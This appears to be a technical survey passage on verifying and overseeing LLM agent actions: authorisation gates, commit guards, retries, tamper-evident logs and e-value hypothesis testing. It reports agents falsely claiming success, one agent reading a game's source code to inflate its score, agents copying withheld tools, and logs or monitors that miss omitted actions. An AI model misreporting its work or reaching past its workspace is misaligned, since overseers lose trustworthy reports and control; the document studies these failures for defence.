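*Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, 2026) proposes a gate that avoids such blocks. The gate lists every complete state consistent with the known facts, looks up the policy's action for each, and authorises an action only if it is the same for every state.

Suppose the policy for the slow web service depends on two facts:

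| Do requests wait for a connection? | Does the server have room? | Action under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Double the pool |
| Yes | No | Call the engineer |
| No | Yes | Inspect slow queries |
| No | No | Inspect slow queries |

If the agent knows that requests are not waiting but doesn't know whether the server has room, two states remain possible. Both lead to inspecting slow queries, so the gate authorises that action. If requests are waiting, the two remaining states lead to different actions, so the gate abstains. The agent then knows to find out whether the server has room.

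In symbols, let C(s) be the set of complete states consistent with the recorded state s, and let π(c) be the policy's action in state c. The gate computes

Act(s) = {π(c) : c ∈ C(s)}

and authorises an action only when this set has exactly one member.

The authorised action is guaranteed to be the one the policy would choose if the agent knew everything, provided the true state is in C(s). This requires every fact recorded as known to be correct and the list of possible values to be complete. If the agent wrongly records that the server has room, the gate will authorise doubling the pool. Such an error could come from an old memory or from evidence the agent gathered while already assuming the answer.

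The gate also doesn't use probabilities. Even after the agent raises its belief about the pool to 0.93, the cause stays "unknown" until someone decides that 0.93 is enough to record it as a fact, and that decision can matter more than the gate's logic.

Shan and colleagues show how easily a system can record an uncertain fact as known. Three language models read the same report of a software vulnerability. Two recorded that an exploit was "confirmed", and the third recorded "unknown". When the system combined these by majority vote, it recorded "confirmed", and the gate authorised an immediate patch. When it used a rule that preserved the disagreement, it recorded "conflicting", which left three actions possible, so the gate correctly abstained.

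They compared several ways of merging the models' answers on 36 cases. The gate should have abstained in 12 and acted in the other 24:

| How the answers were merged | Unsafe passes, of 12 | Failures to act, of 24 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One model's answers only | 3 | 5 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 4 |
| Disagreement preserved | 0 | 7 |
| Last answer overwrites the others | 2–4 | 2–5 |
| A definite answer overrides "unknown" | 6 | 3 |

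Shan and colleagues prove that a merge rule can never authorise more actions by leaving more states possible, so preserving disagreement must be the most cautious of these rules. Majority voting acted in three more of the 24 cases, but the accuracy figures imply that one of those three actions was wrong. Counting its one unsafe pass as well, majority voting gained two correct actions and two incorrect ones.

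The safety difference between the two rules comes from a single case. The correct answers came from the policy that the gate applied, so the test can't reveal a bad policy. No merge rule can detect an error that all three models share.

In another test, a model without the policy chose the right action in about a quarter of runs. This rose to 100% both when code executed the policy and when a model received the full policy, so the improvement came from supplying the policy. Shan and colleagues instead credit it to having code execute the policy.

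### When conditions change after approval

Suppose the engineer approves the pool change at 10:00 and the harness applies it at 10:20. Another team may have used up the server's spare memory in between. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

Many changes in that gap don't matter. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. The refund is still justified if the customer's display name changes or the limit falls to £90, but not if the limit falls to £50 or another worker issues the refund. Each of these changes gives a record a new version number, so checking version numbers would not show which ones matter.

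The ATR system stores the conditions that justify an action and rechecks the ones affected by a change. In 210,000 runs, it stopped every unsafe action without interrupting any safe ones. A version check also stopped every unsafe action, but it sent the agent back to planning after every harmless change. The runs repeated only 15 cases, and developers had written both the conditions and the right answers for them, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software follows its rules.

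*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), a study of commit guards, makes a broader comparison across 16 operations on a real database, such as deleting files and granting access. The experimenters changed the data after the agent had read it but before its action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe, and others were harmless.

| Check at execution | False blocks after harmless changes | Unsafe passes, share of all trials |
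|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 45.5% |
| Relevant facts, checked just before the write | 0% | 45.5% |
| Any change anywhere in the system | 100% | 0% |
| Version number of the record | 80% | 0% |
| Relevant facts, checked as part of the write | 0% | 0% |

Checking the facts just before writing did not prevent unsafe writes, because the experimenters placed each change between the check and the write. With random timing, this check let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes. Making the check part of the write closes the gap, because the database then tests the conditions and writes in one step. This took 0.19 ms, compared with 0.10 ms for the version check.

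A fact check protects only against the dangers its designers listed. Zheng and colleagues added five unlisted dangers, such as an expired approval. The fact check missed all five, while the version check caught three. The version check missed the other two because the relevant changes, such as a worker quota running out, were stored in other tables. For an irreversible action, this extra protection may justify the version check's false blocks.

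The harness should also keep the version number itself instead of relying on the agent to repeat it. If the agent read version 17 but gives 18 in its proposal, and a harmful change then creates version 18, the check passes. When the agents supplied the number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the harness supplied it. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals.

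When the harness blocks an action, the information it returns affects what the agent does next. When the harness reported only that the version had changed and supplied a possibly outdated reading, four small models retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time. When it identified the failed condition and gave the current value, they retried it 1.6% of the time.

Someone may also withdraw an approval while the data stays the same, and a version check can't detect this. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) had coding agents try to publish software after their permission had been revoked. A check of the software's version alone let all 12 releases through, while a check that also covered the permission stopped them all. The added check took less than a millisecond on average.

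When software checks whether an action is approved, every part of the check must refer to the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone grants approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still active, and approval 4 matches the current version. Software that checks these two facts separately would let an agent change the ticket, although no active approval covers version 8.

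### Estimating how long an approval lasts

The verdict-staleness study, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, estimates in advance when an approval will expire. Its rule divides the distance to a safety limit by the speed at which the measured value has recently been moving:

validity = min(maximum validity, margin / volatility).

The volatility is a running average of the size of recent changes, with a weight of 0.1 on the newest change and 0.9 on the previous average.

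Suppose the pool change is safe only while the database server uses less than 80% of its memory. Usage is at 72% and has been moving by about 2 percentage points a minute, so the approval lasts 8 / 2 = 4 minutes. The 4 minutes start when the agent reads the memory usage, not when the engineer approves the change. If the engineer takes ten minutes to approve it, the approval has already expired.

Shraga and colleagues tested the rule in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler, with a delay of eight simulation steps. Without the rule, 3.4% to 24.7% of initially correct approvals had become invalid by the time of the action, compared with 0% to 1.8% of the approvals that the rule let through.

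A rule can achieve low rates like these by blocking almost everything, and the study doesn't give a false-block rate. In the sensor network, however, the average reward was −960 with or without the rule, while a fixed age limit on approvals reduced it to −1,200. Shraga and colleagues did not measure this trade-off in the other four systems.

They also examined four language-model judges in the sensor network. Between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions the judges approved were inadmissible eight steps later, though some had been inadmissible from the start. A faster judge might not have helped much, because the correct verdict had changed almost as often after one step as after eight.

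The estimate can also fail when a value jumps suddenly, because it relies on the value's recent movement. If the harness can reread memory usage as it applies the new pool size, that check is more reliable than an estimated expiry time. The estimate is more useful when the harness can't get a fresh reading in time.

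## Executing the action, observing the result and keeping the record

After the engineer approves the pool change, the harness sends it to the configuration tool. Four things are easy to confuse at this point:

| What happened | In the pool example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The harness sent the command | "Set the maximum to 100" | Whether the tool received it |
| The tool replied | A success code | Whether the service uses the new setting |
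| The effect occurred | The running service can open 100 connections | Whether the response time will fall |
| The agent says the effect occurred | "I have doubled the pool" | Whether any of this is true |

If the restart that loads the new setting fails, the tool may return a success code while the service keeps running with 50 connections. A reading of 780 ms would then not test the belief that the pool is too small, because the pool is still its original size. The harness should therefore check the actual pool size before it compares the response time with the prediction.

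*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, which carries the tool's reply, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. The reply may match only part of the effect. For example, a tool may report success after creating an invoice row without the amount. The check therefore has to cover every part of the intended effect, not just whether the row exists.

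### Timeouts and retries

Sometimes an agent gets no reply to an action. Suppose it sends a payment service a request to charge a customer, and the request times out. The request may never have reached the service, the service may have charged the customer but its reply was lost, or the request may still be in a queue and the charge will go through later. The agent gets the same timeout in all three cases, so the harness should record the outcome as unknown. Retrying without checking what happened is correct if the request was lost, but otherwise it charges the customer twice.

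Some actions are safe to repeat because doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once, a property called idempotence. Setting the pool to 100 connections is idempotent, but charging a card or sending an email is not.

The usual advice is to check the current state before retrying an action. Mansoor and colleagues built this check into a wrapper around each tool. After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper checks whether the effect is present, absent or still unknown, and retries only if it is absent. In simulated customer-activation runs at the highest fault rate, the agent duplicated an action in 72% of runs without the wrapper and 20% with it. The baseline was weak, however, because its prompt told the agent to retry without checking. If the outcome is still unknown when its attempts run out, the wrapper reports a failure, although the action may have succeeded.

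A fresh reading can miss an action that hasn't taken effect yet. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on LIMBO, a set of simulated services that lose, delay and duplicate requests. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked first. When the request was still in flight, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again before the original arrived.

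Li proves that checking alone can't prevent this. Until a delayed request takes effect, every reading is the same as if the request had been lost. An agent that eventually retries a lost request will therefore also retry a delayed one if the delay is long enough.

Waiting helps if the agent knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, an agent that waited 120 seconds before checking completed 99% of tasks without duplicates. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an agent that waited an hour completed only 84% without duplicates, and the average task took 50 minutes.

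An idempotency key, a label the agent sends with the request, works better. The service carries out requests with the same key at most once, so the agent can safely retry with that key. In tests with four models, adding key support to every non-idempotent action reduced the duplicate rate for in-flight requests from 61% to 9%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. The harness can prevent both mistakes by creating the key itself and storing it with the action.

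Being able to check whether an action took effect can even make models more likely to duplicate it. Among non-idempotent actions that had taken effect or were about to, frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of those they could look up, but only 13% of those they could not. Without a way to check, they usually asked a human operator.

### ADF-EA

An unknown outcome must stay in the record when the agent changes its plan. Otherwise the agent could drop the unresolved step from the new plan, or propose the same action again under another name. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei system for agents that control devices, keeps this information outside the agent. The agent proposes actions, while separate software, called the runtime, tracks verified progress, unresolved outcomes and how many actions, retries and readings remain. None of these are reset when the agent makes a new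 plan.

Each device capability has a contract that states when the agent may use it, what effect it should have, what evidence establishes that effect, and what to do after an interruption. In one heating task, the evidence is three consecutive readings between 79 and 81 °C, each no more than 20 seconds old on the simulation's clock. The readings must come from a sensor separate from the heater, and the heater's own success message doesn't count as evidence.

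The rules for repeating an action depend on why the agent wants to repeat it. Suppose a household robot has to open a cabinet, put an object inside and close the cabinet:

| Situation | Example | What the runtime allows |
|---|---|---|
| A reading shows that the action had no effect | The cabinet is still shut after "open" | A retry, if the contract permits one |
| The action worked, but something undid it | The cabinet was open and has swung shut | Opening it again, as a repair |
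| The outcome is unknown | No reading shows where the object is | More readings, or stopping |
| The effect still holds | The cabinet is open | No repetition |

The distinction between a retry and a repair also matters when the agent updates its beliefs. If the cabinet opened and later swung shut, that is not evidence against the agent's belief about how to open it.

Li and colleagues compared ADF-EA with three alternatives on simulated devices under 17 conditions, including missing, outdated and misattributed readings. The alternatives were ToolGate, which checks conditions before and after each call; the wrapper from Mansoor and colleagues; and a method that sent every request straight to the device. All four methods started from the same list of requests, and the experiment used no language model. The task could be completed under 14 of the conditions, and the other three tested whether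 the method would stop safely.

| Result | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Mansoor and colleagues | Direct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Completed with adequate evidence, of 14 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Completion accepted although the goal was unmet, of 17 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Improper repetitions | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Safe stops, of 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The 17 conditions are variations on three tasks and test the distinctions that ADF-EA was designed to make. Li and colleagues also wrote their own versions of the two published alternatives. In a separate test on six new combinations of known actions, ADF-EA completed five and each alternative completed all six. ADF-EA failed the other one because its software wrongly required some action to produce a condition that already held.

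In a further test, a language model chose the actions in a simulated home. In three runs, something closed the container before the agent could put the object inside. The agent reopened it each time and finished the task. In three other runs, the object was in place but the system never received evidence of it. The runtime blocked every attempt to repeat the placement, and the agent stopped with the container still open. Li and colleagues prove that such a failure to finish is sometimes unavoidable. If success and failure look identical until the agent acts again, no method can guarantee that the agent will finish the task without ever duplicating the action or wrongly claiming success.

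ADF-EA also prevented false claims of completion in a simulated task about leaving a room. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly declared the task complete in 6 of 18 runs when it controlled the devices directly, and in none with ADF-EA. The number of model calls rose from 89 to 118 with ADF-EA.

### False success claims

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim to have finished when they haven't, using 9,876 customer-service conversations from the benchmark tau2-bench. In one case, an airline agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database contained no refund. Among failed tasks, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of airline and retail cases and in 3% of telecom cases. Across all conversations, the rate was about 6%.

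In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, which may have discouraged false claims. But this was the only set of tasks with that feature, so other differences could explain the low rate of false claims. The rate varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

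Advani classified these conversations by phrases in the agent's last message, and human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of a sample of the labels. On AppWorld, no interpretation was necessary because agents record "success" or "fail" in a database. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs studied, excluding runs without a recorded status and two agent designs that always recorded success.

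The models in Advani's study are older than those in use in late 2026, but the problem persists. In LIMBO, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated an action. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report.

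Asking another model to read the transcript does little to help detect false successes. Advani tested how well five model judges, given several prompts, ranked false successes as more suspicious than real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.64, because the judges tended to take confident wording as a sign of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half its flags were wrong.

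Passing tests can also give an agent unjustified confidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task that required the same database indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes for some tables.

### StateGate

*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's work by reading the files it produced. It divides a long task into stages and keeps two accounts of progress. The agent writes its claimed state, but only the controlling program can write the authoritative state. At the end of each stage, a validator looks for the required files on disk. If any are missing, it gives the agent a list of them and the stage runs again. After too many failed attempts, the whole task stops.

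Huang and colleagues tested StateGate on a software audit with one hidden security flaw. An agent with a single long prompt prepared and analysed six source files. A staged workflow that relied on the agent's own reports of its progress produced 25,232 files, of which the agent analysed 19. With StateGate, the agent produced 178 files, analysed all of them and found the flaw, which the other three set-ups missed.

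This result comes from a single task, and StateGate also gives each stage a fresh agent with restricted tools, so the file checks may not explain the whole difference. The percentage of files analysed can also mislead, since the agent with six files scored 100% too. A file's existence shows only that something wrote it, so a gate that only counts files would accept empty ones. To find gates that can never fail, StateGate's developers tamper with sample files and check that the gate reports an error.

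### Observations shaped by the belief under test

Even a genuine observation can be a poor test, because the agent decides where to look. Suppose the operations agent believes the pool is too small, so it searches the logs for "waiting for connection" and finds 40 matches in the past hour. The service may log that many in any busy hour. If so, the result has a likelihood ratio near 1 and should hardly change the belief. The agent could find out by running the same search on an hour when the service was fast.

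Beránek (2026), in *Constraining the Commit Boundary*, calls this problem "apparent verification" and examines it in entity resolution, the task of deciding whether different records refer to the same person or company. An agent that wrongly thinks two companies are one might search for both names together and find pages that mention both. These pages match the search but don't show that the companies are the same. Each page can still make the agent more confident and shape its next search.

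Beránek's proposed safeguard separates evidence that the agent may use in its reasoning from evidence that can justify a lasting change, such as merging two records. Retrieved material starts as unverified. A separate process can accept it as support for one claim if that process records the source and the reason for accepting it. The agent's confidence is not a sufficient reason, and neither is a "verified" label from a language model or agreement among unverified results. Results don't count as independent if they are recorded as coming from the same search, hypothesis or source. If support is missing or evidence conflicts, the merge has to wait.

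Beránek doesn't claim that this prevents wrong hypotheses or biased searches. Unverified material can still influence the agent's reasoning, so its beliefs can drift even when the database stays correct. The safeguard also can't detect a common origin that nobody recorded, and it depends on a sound policy and a reliable process for accepting evidence. Beránek has not implemented or tested it.

### What the record contains

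For the pool change, the record might contain these entries:

| Entry | Source | Content |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | The belief, its probability, the prediction and the falsification condition |
| 2 | Authorisation service | The approved action, who approved it and when the approval expires |
| 3 | Harness | The exact command about to be sent, with its idempotency key |
| 4 | Configuration tool | A success code |
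| 5 | Running service | Maximum pool size: 100 |
| 6 | Monitoring system | Response time after ten minutes: 780 ms, with the query that produced it |
| 7 | Agent | Its report of what happened |

Each entry also needs a time and a sequence number. The harness writes entry 3 before it sends the command, so if it crashes, an entry 3 without a reply means that the outcome is unknown. Entry 6 includes the query so that anyone reading the record can check whether several observations came from the same search.

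Because nobody can change a stored entry, the agent can't move its threshold after seeing the result. If the monitoring system turns out to have been faulty, the harness adds a correction that refers to the original entry, so a reader can still see what the agent knew when it revised its belief. *Kepler* and the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a scheme for tracking hypotheses, also rely on event logs.

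Hashes make later edits detectable. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for a log that links its entries by hashes, as Faramesh's does:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

Here eᵢ is the entry in a fixed format, ‖ joins the two pieces of data, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes 780 to 480 in entry 6, the stored hash no longer matches the entry. Recalculating that hash breaks the link to entry 7, so they would also have to recalculate every later hash in the log.

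Someone with full access could edit an entry and recalculate every hash after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore recommends storing the latest hash separately, somewhere that person can't alter. Its design also allows old private data to be erased from the log without breaking the chain, because the hashes are computed from a fingerprint of the data, not the data itself.

### What an intact record can omit

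A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never recorded in it, and losing the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that still passes every check. Shaw demonstrated this with a service that authorises agents' actions. When the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk, crashes in five test runs erased the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent out, and every chain still passed verification.

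The remedy is to save each decision before sending it. Shaw tested this rule in 70 runs covering 155,946 requests and 13 kinds of fault, and found no missing decisions. Saving the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. The log contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived too late, so a recorded approval doesn't prove that the action ran.

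Saving entries promptly doesn't help if the agent or its operator leaves them out. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a company whose agent's log lists three external emails and passes every integrity check, while the company's mail gateway shows four. The log would look the same whether or not the agent had sent the fourth email, so inspecting the log alone could not settle the question.

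Zhao therefore recommends a second record that the agent and its operators don't control. An experiment Zhao cites introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28. For the pool change, the second record could be the database server's connection log.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent monitors at the points an agent's actions must pass through, such as tool calls and memory writes. Each monitor numbers the events it detects, so a deleted event leaves a gap in the numbering. The numbering doesn't reveal actions that take an unmonitored route, because they are never numbered.

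## Deciding whether a prediction has failed

The harness has to compare the recorded prediction with the recorded observation. In a game where the same move always has the same effect, a single cell on the screen that differs from the prediction is a mismatch. Noisy measurements such as response times need a statistical rule.

### Exact comparison in Kepler

*Kepler*, an ARC-AGI-3 harness that Wensen Wu documented in September 2026, uses exact comparison to interrupt plans. As in Twin, a coding agent writes the game's rules as a program, and the harness makes the planned moves one at a time. Before each move, a tool runs the program to predict the next screen. If any predicted cell is wrong, the tool cancels the rest of the plan and returns the case that contradicted the program.

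The program can leave some cells of its prediction blank, such as those in a progress bar or an animated area, and the tool compares only the rest. This prevents false alarms about details that don't affect the plan. But blank cells can't reveal a mistake, and if the program leaves every cell blank, the tool labels the move "unverified" and makes it anyway. If the program crashes, the tool prints a warning and makes the move. A mistaken plan can therefore continue where the agent knows least about the game. A harness could limit this by returning control to the agent after each unpredicted move, whereas blocking all such moves would stop the agent from exploring.

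Kepler scored 100.00 on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 5 and 95.97 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are for a final attempt, made after the agent has explored and solved a game and written its solution as a program. The harness then plays that program from the start without the model. The scored levels took 7,292 actions with Opus, while the logs of the whole campaign contain at least 13,688. ARC Prize's evaluation counts exploration and stops a level after five times the human baseline, so Kepler's scores are not comparable with the official ones.

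Wu developed the harness in stages and ran each stage once on all 25 games with Opus:

| Stage | Main change | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Initial loop | Prediction check on each move | 97.78 |
| Added discipline | Stricter guards, partial predictions, automatic final attempt | 94.01 |
| Guard corrections | Warnings replace most hard stops | 96.51 |
| Certify and replay | The harness plays the final attempt | 98.86 |
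| Release | Animation frames, repairs | 100.00 |

The whole-board score fell 3.77 points with the stricter guards. One game, sp80, accounts for 2.7 of those points. Its score fell from 82.16 to 14.29 after the harness began forcing the agent to restart its attempts. Wu also found two guards that together could deadlock the agent. The drop is probably real, since whole-board scores vary by only one or two points from run to run, but the stage changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which guard was responsible.

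### Failures that the comparison missed

In one run, the agent found the game's source code and read all 2,172 lines. It scored 100 with no wrong predictions and took fewer actions than a run that didn't use the code. Wu had already cited the result as evidence that the harness worked. A clean rerun scored 46.91. Wu voided the original run and moved the game files out of the agents' workspaces. The agents can still read the rest of the disk, so an audit now searches the logs for access to those files.

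A broken planner went unnoticed for longer. The search program supplied with Kepler crashed every time an agent called it, through five full boards. The agents wrote their own search programs instead, so scores stayed high, logs stayed consistent, and checks on outcomes could not detect the fault. Wu now tests each tool directly.

The experiment meant to measure the harness's contribution also failed. Wu gave six agents only basic tools for viewing the game and acting, but the full set was elsewhere on the same disk. Three agents copied the missing tools, and the other three wrote short programs that called the originals. All six ended up with a world model. Wu withdrew the conclusion that the harness gave roughly no net advantage, and the harness's contribution remains unmeasured. *Kepler* also cites a score of 96.2 from a much simpler set-up, Claude Code with an 11-line prompt, so the model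 may account for most of the performance.

What the agent can observe also limits the comparison. In the last level of sp80, the agent wrote in its notes that its program reproduced 4,655 of 4,670 recorded transitions, and it attributed the other 15 to signals that the game was over. It searched about 410 million configurations without finding a solution under the rules it had learned. When Wu supplied the animation frames as well as the final screen after each move, the agent identified a rule about how a falling object is deflected. The frames may not have been necessary, since the earlier data also contained clues.

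### Tolerances and false alarms

A prediction about response time needs a tolerance. Widening the tolerance reduces false alarms (declaring that a prediction has failed when the change worked) but increases missed failures.

Take a closer case than the 780 ms reading. Suppose that one-minute averages vary around 460 ms if the change worked and around 560 ms if it didn't, in both cases with a standard deviation of 40 ms. Assuming that the variation follows a bell curve, three possible rules give these error rates:

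| Rule for declaring failure | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reading above 500 ms | 16% | 7% |
| One reading above 540 ms | 2% | 31% |
| Average of four readings above 510 ms | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Moving the limit reduces one type of error but increases the other, while more data reduces both. The last row assumes that the four readings are independent. Readings taken a minute apart are affected by the same traffic, so the real improvement would be smaller.

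An agent can also apply a tolerance across many predictions. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a running violation score for each learned hypothesis and stops using a hypothesis only when its score exceeds a threshold. This keeps one odd result from removing a good hypothesis, but the agent may act on a bad one for longer.

### Why repeated looks inflate error

Suppose the harness checks every minute for ten minutes and declares failure at the first reading above the 540 ms limit. If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%, compared with about 2% for a single check. An agent that keeps checking until a reading falls below the limit, then declares success, could make the opposite error and miss a real failure.

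A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. When there is no effect, rejecting the null hypothesis whenever p is below 0.05 gives a false positive 5% of the time, but only if the experimenter tests once. The rate is higher if the experimenter recalculates the p-value as data arrive and stops once it is low enough, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls "peeking".

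*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated a fair coin and tested for bias at five points during 200 tosses. At least one test wrongly found bias in 16.5% of runs. In a simulated school trial with 100 looks at the data, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found false positives in 37.6% of runs. Repeated testing can raise the rate to 100% if data are unlimited, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015). *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. An agent that can rerun an analysis in seconds has many more opportunities to do this.

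The simplest remedy is to fix one reading and its deadline in advance, as the pool prediction does. An agent that needs to decide as it goes whether to keep taking readings can use e-values instead. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout of a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor doesn't make money on average, so a large payout is evidence against the hypothesis.

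The error guarantee holds because an e-value averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis. If it reached 10 in more than 10% of cases, those cases alone would bring the average above 1. In general, the chance of reaching 1/α under the null hypothesis is at most α. The bettor can also stake the winnings on the next test, which means multiplying the e-values. As long as each new bet is fair given everything seen so far, the product keeps the same guarantee no matter when the bettor stops.

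In the simulations above, sequential tests based on e-values kept false positives to 3.1% for the coin and about 2% for the school trial. These rates are well below 5%, so the tests need stronger evidence to detect a real effect.

### POPPER's procedure

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use e-values to combine tests that language models design. Their system, POPPER, takes a hypothesis such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signalling protein of the immune system. The null hypothesis is that ZAP70 does not regulate it. POPPER then repeats these steps:

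1. A design agent proposes a sub-hypothesis, something measurable that should hold if the gene does regulate interleukin-2. It sees the structure of the available data tables, but not the data.
2. A separate model call scores how relevant the test is to the main hypothesis, and POPPER discards tests with low scores.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the total so far.
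5. If the total reaches 1/α, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis. Otherwise it proposes another test, up to a fixed limit.

Despite its name, POPPER tries to falsify the null hypothesis rather than the agent's hypothesis, so a rejection supports the agent's hypothesis. If POPPER doesn't reach the threshold, it has failed to find enough support for the agent's hypothesis but hasn't refuted it. POPPER still instructs the model that writes the final summary to answer "False" in that case. An agent that treated this answer as a refutation would give up many true beliefs.

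The conversion comes from *E-values* (2019), which defines a family of functions that turn any valid p-value into an e-value. POPPER uses

e = κ·p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

Its published examples match κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. Under the null hypothesis, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so e averages exactly 1. A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, so only p-values below 0.25 increase the total.

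Huang and colleagues tested hypotheses at α = 0.1, so the total had to reach 10. Their example for ZAP70 works out as follows:

| Round | What the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Total |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | ZAP70 protein binding to others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | ZAP70 activity rising and falling with pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
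| 3 | Variants that affect ZAP70 activity also affecting the pathway | none | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Rare ZAP70 variants linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.7 |

The paper reports a final total of 30.78 but gives no result for the third test. That total follows only if the missing result counts as 0.5, apart from a small difference due to rounded p-values. Leaving the test out would give about 61.5.

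The POPPER paper is inconsistent about how to count a failed test. According to the main text, POPPER records a failed attempt and moves on, and the paper's algorithm leaves failed tests out of the total. In a transcript for another gene, LCP2, the execution agent reports that it can't run a test and enters a default p-value of 1.0, and the total becomes 0.5. The total for ZAP70 exceeds the threshold either way, but counting the failure as 0.5 is safer, because leaving out failed tests would make the remaining evidence look too strong if agents tend to give up on tests that are going badly.

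### When POPPER's assumptions fail

The error guarantee depends on three assumptions. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every sub-test must also be true. Each e-value must be valid given all the data used so far. The decision to stop may depend only on those data.

In the LCP2 transcript, POPPER accepted the hypothesis that LCP2 regulates interleukin-2 because of a test that didn't support it. After three rounds, the combined e-value was only 0.41. The fourth test, of whether LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere, gave p = 0.00008, an e-value of about 56, which raised the combined value to 22.7. But a gene can be active in immune tissue without regulating interleukin-2, and the design agent rejected a very similar test for a third gene, RAB39A, for this reason. POPPER's conclusion about LCP2 was still correct according to the benchmark.

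In the RAB39A case, the answer was wrong. The agent planned to test whether variants near the gene affect immune traits related to interleukin-2, but it looked up variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The resulting p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ raised the combined e-value to around a million. Because POPPER multiplies e-values, one misinterpreted result can outweigh many sound ones.

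The four tests for the gene GRAP2 all use the same table of gene activity, and three measure GRAP2's correlation with interleukin-2 in slightly different ways. A chance correlation would therefore appear in all three, but POPPER multiplies their e-values as if each test added new evidence, reaching 20.9. The cautious conversion from p-values to e-values limits the harm. A single test reaches an e-value of 10 only if its p-value is 0.0025 or lower, and even multiplying the e-values of five copies of one test would reach 10 just under 10% of the time under the null hypothesis. Trying several variants of a test and keeping the best would remove this protection.

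The second assumption also requires the agents' training to be independent of the data. That is hard to ensure for public databases that scientists have written about for years, because a model's training text may show which tests will succeed.

Finally, the p-values must be valid. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, asked two agents to analyse the same US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both agents did so using defensible methods, the first with a p-value of 0.0006 and the second with 0.855. POPPER's formula would convert 0.0006 into an e-value of 20, enough to reject the null hypothesis in one step. But the formula can't correct for an agent that chose its method to get the result.

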